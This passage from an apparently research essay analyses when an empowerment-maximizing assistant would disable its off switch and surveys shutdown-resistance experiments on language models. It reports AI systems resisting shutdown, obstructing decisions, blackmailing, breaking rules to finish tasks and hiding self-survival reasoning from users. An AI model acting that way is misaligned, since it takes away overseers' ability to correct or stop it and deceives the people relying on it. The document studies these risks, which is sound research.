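The planning for breakdown that Heitzig and Potham suggest would assume a breakdown rate above 1 minus the discount factor, which is 1% per period here. Suppose the assistant assumes a 2% chance of permanent breakdown each period, after which the principal has the same 90 goals as after destruction. For decisions about the buttons, this is equivalent to lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. The tolerated destroy rate triples to about 0.26%, because being destroyed makes less difference if the assistant was going to fail anyway.

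This is a better way to shorten the horizon because it affects only the period over which the assistant expects to be useful. A coma would outlast the breakdown, so the assistant still counts that harm at the full 0.99.

Expecting a breakdown also gives the assistant a reason to teach the principal. What the principal can do alone will matter for a long time after the breakdown, so teaching one skill is now worth about 2.7 times as much as adding one joint ability. The main drawback is that designers may have to give the assistant a pessimistic estimate of its own reliability, and it would then put too little effort into help whose benefits come only over many years.

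Planning for corruption, after which human power counts as negative, can make shutdown attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corrupted assistant would leave the principal with only 50 goals for good. The result depends on the assumed chance of corruption per period:

- At 0.1%, the tolerated destroy rate is about 0.4%.
- Between about 0.131% and 0.143%, the assistant keeps its destroy button at any destroy rate and would still rather run.
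- Above 0.143%, it would rather be destroyed at once, so it has a reason to provoke a press.

The useful range is very narrow, and it depends on how much damage designers assume a corrupted assistant would do. If it would leave the principal with one goal instead of 50, the range lies around a 0.0012% chance of corruption. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so designers who relied on this method would probably get an assistant that resists shutdown or one that seeks it.

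### Maximizing less hard

Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximization because any measure of power will leave out something important, and an assistant that fully maximizes the measure will exploit whatever was left out. But soft maximization weakens the incentive to cooperate as well as the incentive to resist.

Repetition makes this worse if the assistant can do something irreversible. Suppose the chance of destruction is 0.05% per period. Keeping both buttons then scores −0.9916 and disabling both scores −1, so the objective favours keeping them. Suppose also that the assistant can permanently cut both wires in any period. With the softness setting of 5 that Heitzig and Potham used in their simulation, it leaves the wires alone only about 51% of the time. The chance that both buttons still work after ten such choices is about 0.1%.

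Raising the setting to about 540 would make the assistant leave the wires alone 99% of the time in each period. But the assistant is hardly soft at that setting, so if the chance of destruction were 1%, it would almost always disable its destroy button.

Heitzig and Potham describe a similar danger with an assistant that opens boxes of switches and hands some of them to a person. A few of the switches would destroy the world, and a soft maximizer always has some chance of flipping one. They suggest that the assistant should plan as if it will later choose very softly, which makes it wary of its own mistakes, but choose much less softly when it acts. An assistant that expected to make such mistakes would also value its continued running less, so it would have less reason to protect itself.

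### Using empowerment as a constraint

Designers could also give the assistant some other aim, such as learning and satisfying its principal's preferences, and use empowerment only to rule actions out. Heitzig and Potham propose permitting an action only if the expected long-term score after it is at least as high as it would be if human power stayed at today's level for ever:

expected long-term score ≥ −(today's number of goals)^α / (1 − γ)

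This version is for one principal. The original uses the combined power of everyone affected, so an assistant could also resist one person's order to stop because other people depend on it.

Suppose both buttons work and the chance of destruction is 0.05%. The principal has 102 goals today, which puts the threshold at −0.9804. Letting the principal destroy the assistant scores −1.1111, and obeying a pause scores −0.9927. Both scores are below the threshold, so the constraint would stop the assistant from obeying even if its main aim were to do what the principal wants.

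The three policies for the buttons also fail, scoring between −0.9916 and −1. With a working pause button, the assistant expects some pauses whatever it does, and losing a button removes options, so no choice keeps human power at today's level. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints of this kind can leave no permissible action.

They also mention a constraint with a fixed reference point, under which long-term power must not fall below its starting level. If the starting point is the day before the assistant arrived, when the principal could attain 90 goals, the threshold is −1.1111, and destroying the assistant meets it exactly. But if the principal has since grown out of practice and could attain only 80 goals alone, destroying the assistant would score −1.25, and the constraint would forbid it. The assistant would then have to stay on for the people who had come to depend on it, unless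 the constraint had also prevented that dependence.

A constraint that permits shutdown gives the assistant no reason to accept being shut down. That reason has to come from the assistant's main aim, which brings in all the difficulties of preference learning.

### Comparing with a world in which the assistant is off

The choice of reference point is a familiar problem in research on side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted to limit the damage that an agent does when its designers have given it the wrong task. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them:

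penalty = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

Q_i is the total reward the agent could collect from then on if it pursued goal i. The agent maximizes its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty, which is first rescaled. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalizes only decreases in the agent's ability to reach states of the world.

In both methods, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the principal is about to press the switch, and ignore the options that the buttons add. The same two outcomes then look quite different:

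| Baseline | Goals in baseline | Obey (90 goals) | Stay on (100 goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How things were at the start, with the assistant running | 100 | Loss of 10 | No change |
| The assistant never acted | 90 | No change | Gain of 10 |
| The assistant does nothing from this moment, so the press takes effect | 90 | No change | Gain of 10 |

Shutdown counts as a loss only against the baseline in which the assistant is running. Of the other two baselines, the one in which the assistant never acted can give it a reason to undo its past help. If the assistant has taught the principal something, this baseline counts the principal's new knowledge as a change on every later day. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. They avoid this with the remaining baseline, which compares each action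 only with doing nothing at that moment.

That comparison has to cover enough future steps. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. With a discount factor of 0.99, disabling the switch now has a value of 100. Doing nothing now has a value of 99, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, when it should be about 100. Turner and colleagues correct this by simulating several steps of doing nothing before comparing.

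Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some jobs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that an agent is not penalized for damage that would also have happened if it had done nothing. If the agent is driving, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel. A better baseline, such as following the road, is hard to define in a way that works for every task.

Turner and colleagues penalize increases as well as decreases in what an agent can do, because penalizing only decreases would let the agent hide from the people trying to correct it. An agent that is off can't pursue anything, so avoiding shutdown only increases what it can do. Their own decrease-only version failed an off-switch test. Nayebi uses their penalty, including its comparison with doing nothing, for the low-impact term of his framework.

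Both methods measure what the agent can do, whereas an empowerment-maximizing assistant measures what its principal can do. Subtracting the off-world score from every period's score wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the order of W0, W1 and W2. Penalizing every change in the total number of options doesn't work either. If staying on against the principal's will adds 10 goals and ordinary help also adds 10, a penalty of λ per goal makes each worth 10 × (1 − λ). The assistant then has a reason to do both if λ is below 1, and neither if λ is above 1.

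Comparing goals one at a time does distinguish leaving the switch working from disabling it. In the off world, the woman can reach four places and have a quiet evening with the assistant off. With the assistant running and the switch working, she can still do all five and reach twelve more places. If the assistant disables the switch, she gains the twelve places but loses the quiet evening. A rule that penalizes only decreases, goal by goal, therefore penalizes disabling the switch but not leaving it working. The same rule failed for Turner and colleagues because they applied it to the agent's abilities, and shutdown leaves the agent with none to lose.

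Suppose the assistant in the button model loses points in every period when the principal hasn't permanently stopped it and has no way to. A penalty of about 0.0012 points per period, roughly what the assistant's help adds to its score, is enough to make it keep the destroy button at any destroy rate. This penalty works, where a weight on the unused button failed, because the penalty ends once the principal has used the button.

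With Heitzig and Potham's attainment capabilities, the rule would also discourage some manipulation. If the assistant distracts the woman so well that she presses the switch only half the times she wants quiet, her chance of getting a quiet evening falls by half, which lowers the assistant's score. But persuading her that she never wants quiet evenings would not lower the score, because she would be just as able to have one.

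This is close to Carey and Everitt's non-obstruction, under which having the assistant on never leaves a person worse off, whatever their values. Carey and Everitt credit Turner and Dennis with the idea that non-obstruction can justify corrigibility, and give proofs that support it. But a ban on making any goal harder would stop the assistant from doing almost anything. Turner and colleagues remark, for example, that someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. Designers would have to decide which small losses to ignore, and to include having the assistant off among the goals.

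### When being off stops counting as a loss

Several of these changes only shrink the incentive, although they work better together. If the principal can attain 99 goals alone and the assistant assumes a 2% chance of breakdown, the destroy rate the assistant tolerates rises to about 1.5%, roughly 18 times the original. That may be enough for a person who almost never wants to get rid of the assistant for good, but not for someone who has decided to do so, because the assistant is then almost certain of a press.

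To remove the incentive to disable the switch, designers have to make sure that the assistant scores at least as well by leaving the switch in place, however likely a press is. A discount factor of zero does this by making the assistant ignore the future. A lasting weight on being off, or a goal-by-goal comparison with the world where the assistant is off, does it while still counting the future. A plain count of options includes neither, so designers have to decide that the power to stop the assistant matters as much as all the help it gives. Even then, an assistant that scores more while running than while off gains if the principal stops wanting to press the switch.

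## What experiments have shown

According to the calculations, an empowerment-maximizing assistant will protect itself when its help is valuable and its principal is likely to switch it off. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly. The known experiments on such assistants did not include an off switch, and the experiments that did include one used other kinds of AI.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld to increase the power of one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a certain square, but a locked door was in the way and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know the person's destination, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how someone with each goal would behave, then learned by trial and error which of its actions gave the person more power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked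 the door and stepped aside to let the person through.

The experiment shows that, at least in a tiny world, the objective can produce a useful series of actions without the robot guessing what the person wants. The robot stepped aside because it was blocking the person's path, not out of deference, though it may look that way. Shutdown, by contrast, reduces the person's options by removing the robot. The gridworld had no off switch, and Heitzig and Potham analysed the pause and destroy buttons only theoretically.

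AvE, the Overcooked assistant and Empower also had no off switch to protect. The shutdown tests in Biyani and colleagues' survey of earlier work all concern advanced language models, though a relevant test could exist that they don't list.

### Simple agents with an off switch

An older gridworld included an off switch, but its agents were not trying to empower anyone. Turner and colleagues used it to test attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing what it could do later. The agent earned a point for reaching a goal square, but the game shut it down after two steps unless it disabled the switch. It couldn't reach the goal in two steps, so the best result was to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

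| Agent | Disabled the switch? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | It could then reach the goal |
| Full method | No | Staying on greatly changed what it could do later |
| Baseline: the agent had never acted | No | Staying on greatly changed what it could do later |
| Baseline: the starting state | Yes | It could still disable the switch at the start, so disabling it seemed a small change |
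| Looks only one idle step ahead | Yes | It could still disable the switch after one idle step, so disabling it seemed a small change |
| Penalty for decreases only | Yes | Staying on decreased nothing |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Staying on decreased nothing |

The starting-state and one-step agents left the switch alone only when the penalty's weight was above 1. At those weights, reaching the goal was no longer worth anything to them, so they had little reason to stay on.

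These results support the earlier point that the choice of baseline can determine whether the agent disables the off switch. They provide much less evidence about deference, because the shutdown ran on a timer and so didn't indicate to the agent that anyone was unhappy with its work.

### Language models with unfinished work

Since 2025, most shutdown tests have used language models. In the best-known one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

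According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers told it that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. *The Law of Stop* reports that models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

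A Google DeepMind team built a similar test and described it in July 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. It used a stricter standard, under which anything other than immediate compliance counted as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at these rates, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
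| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

Biyani and colleagues found much lower rates of resistance in ordinary programming work with 2026 models. Across 63,000 trials, seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs and 3.6% of the time on command-line tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting.

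Those models could check whether a request was genuine. In separate runs without that check, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks was 23% instead of 0%, and Qwen's was 47.5%. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only how models responded to requests they had already received. A model would therefore have scored perfectly if it had persuaded its operator never to send one.

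### Staying on for someone else's sake

An empowerment-maximizing assistant would resist shutdown because someone needs it, and a few tests come close to that situation. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, counting everything from a brief protest to active obstruction. In 70% of those cases, the outcome the person needed never happened. Resistance rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

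In one scenario, a person asks a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 10% of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, they resisted in 54%. The agents could have protected the clinic by telling the person about the notes, so Zhang and colleagues counted keeping or copying the memory as resistance. In another pair of scenarios, agents protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64% of episodes and themselves in 51%, though that difference could be due to chance.

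Zhang and colleagues also varied how well the work would go without the agent, which is the closest existing test of dependence. In one hospital pharmacy scenario, the fallback had about a 30% chance of covering the agent's work. Across the 12 basic scenarios, agents resisted and the needed outcome did not happen in 24% of episodes. This rate fell to about 16% when a fallback fully covered the work.

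The theory predicts that resistance would fall, but it fell by only a third. If agents resisted only to keep people from losing help, a complete fallback or a better successor should have removed the resistance. Announcing a better successor lowered the 24% by only 5 points, which could be chance. Some agents may not have trusted the description of the fallback or the successor, since it was only one sentence long. In these scenarios, the person also leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent, so the results show what agents do when left to choose. They don't show whether agents would defy someone who pressed a switch.

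Zhang and colleagues found that the agents gave mixed reasons for resisting. Agents mentioned their own fate in 37% of the episodes with resistance, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3 cited other people most often, and they usually objected openly. In 47 of the 67 episodes in which Kimi K3 resisted, its recorded reasoning was mainly about the users who depended on it.

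However, a model's stated reasons can mislead. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, resisted in 79 episodes. Its recorded reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of them, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. Acting as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, it recommended keeping itself available, citing its troubleshooting experience and the risks of the transition. An assistant that was really trying to help the university might have made the same argument.

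Disguised resistance to shutdown is difficult to score. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a rubric that counts arguments against shutdown as shutdown avoidance if they are based on transition risks or users' dependence. The rubric would catch disguised resistance, but it could also penalize an honest warning. If switching off an assistant would also stop a user's insulin pump, the user needs to know that before deciding. A better measure would be whether the assistant stops when the user has heard the warning and still presses the switch.

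### Survival, unfinished work or unclear instructions

Google DeepMind attributes Gemini's behaviour in the maths tests to unclear instructions. The user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. In the runs where Gemini had been told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, its reasoning cited a need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team saw a risk of accidents but little evidence of a drive to survive, though it didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

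A commenter replied that clear instructions may outweigh the model's reasons for staying on without removing them. Staying on helps with almost any task, so a more capable model will keep finding those reasons, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that is useful. Another participant saw evidence of models staying on to finish a particular task, but not of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The first commenter answered that reasoning about particular tasks was the whole concern.

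That reasoning is enough to make an empowerment-maximizing assistant resist shutdown. Telling it that shutdown comes first, which worked on Gemini, may not work here. Gemini is a language model trained to follow instructions, while an assistant that values only its principal's options has no reason to follow an instruction for its own sake.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides more evidence that models break rules to finish tasks. The study gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that broke the rules, such as moving another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the approved method raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, while describing the task as critical made no difference. Only some of the shortcuts involved shutdown, so the results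 tell us more about rule-breaking in general than about resistance to shutdown.

Unfinished work doesn't explain all of the resistance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which agents resisted and the needed outcome didn't happen fell from 24% to 12%. Agents cited their own fate when resisting in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the threat of replacement made no difference, but Gemini was explicitly instructed to put shutdown first, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agents decided for themselves. Concern about their own fate could still affect how agents act when they have no such instruction.

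In a 2025 Anthropic study, models learned from fictional company emails that someone planned to shut them down, and some resorted to blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the models sometimes based their arguments on their value to the organization. But it adds that the scenario left harmful action as the only way to preserve their goal, so they may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

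Prompts that stress a model's goal can't easily explain every result. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation when prompts no longer stressed the model's goal. But Dawn Song, whose team found models protecting other models from shutdown, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

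The evidence as a whole suggests that shutdown resistance has several causes, whose importance varies with the model and the situation. None of it shows what an AI would do if its only aim were to empower a person. Clark considers it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### A test with known motives

Researchers could avoid guessing at an assistant's motives by setting its objective themselves. Heitzig and Potham's gridworld robot would be a good candidate. Researchers could add an off switch and a hidden fault, then vary how much the person can do without the robot and how well the person's presses of the switch match whether the fault is present.

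Suppose the woman's assistant is faulty on 10% of days and can't tell which. On a good day she can reach sixteen places (4 bits), and on a faulty day the assistant takes her to the same place whatever she asks. In one version, she presses the switch on 90% of faulty days and about 1% of good ones. In the other, she presses it on a random 10% of days. She presses it on 10% of days overall in both versions, so an assistant that only counts presses can't tell them apart.

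The table shows how many bits a day she would gain on average if the assistant left the switch in place instead of removing it. It excludes the small value of the switch as an extra option.

| Places she can reach alone | Her presses | Assistant that knows how presses relate to faults | Assistant that assumes presses are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Track faults | +0.26 | −0.06 |
| 8 | Random | −0.06 | −0.06 |
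| 2 | Track faults | +0.06 | −0.26 |
| 2 | Random | −0.26 | −0.26 |

An assistant that treats presses of the off switch as evidence should keep the switch when presses track faults and remove it when they are random. An assistant that assumes presses are random should remove it in all four cases. In every comparison, the case for keeping the switch is weaker when the user depends more on the assistant. If she could reach only one place without the assistant, even reliable presses would not justify keeping the switch, because she would gain nothing by stopping a faulty assistant.

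The test should also let the assistant ignore a press. When presses track faults, a press means a 90% chance of a fault, so ignoring it would leave her with only 0.4 bits on average. Ignoring a random press would leave her with 3.6 bits, more than she would have with the assistant off in any of these cases.

Researchers could then run the same conditions on language models, with the same instructions about shutdown throughout. They could also add a condition in which an equally good assistant takes over the moment this one stops. This would help to separate resistance for the woman's sake from resistance aimed at keeping the model itself running, because only the second motive would still give it a reason to stay on. The researchers would also need to record any attempt to distract her or talk her out of pressing.
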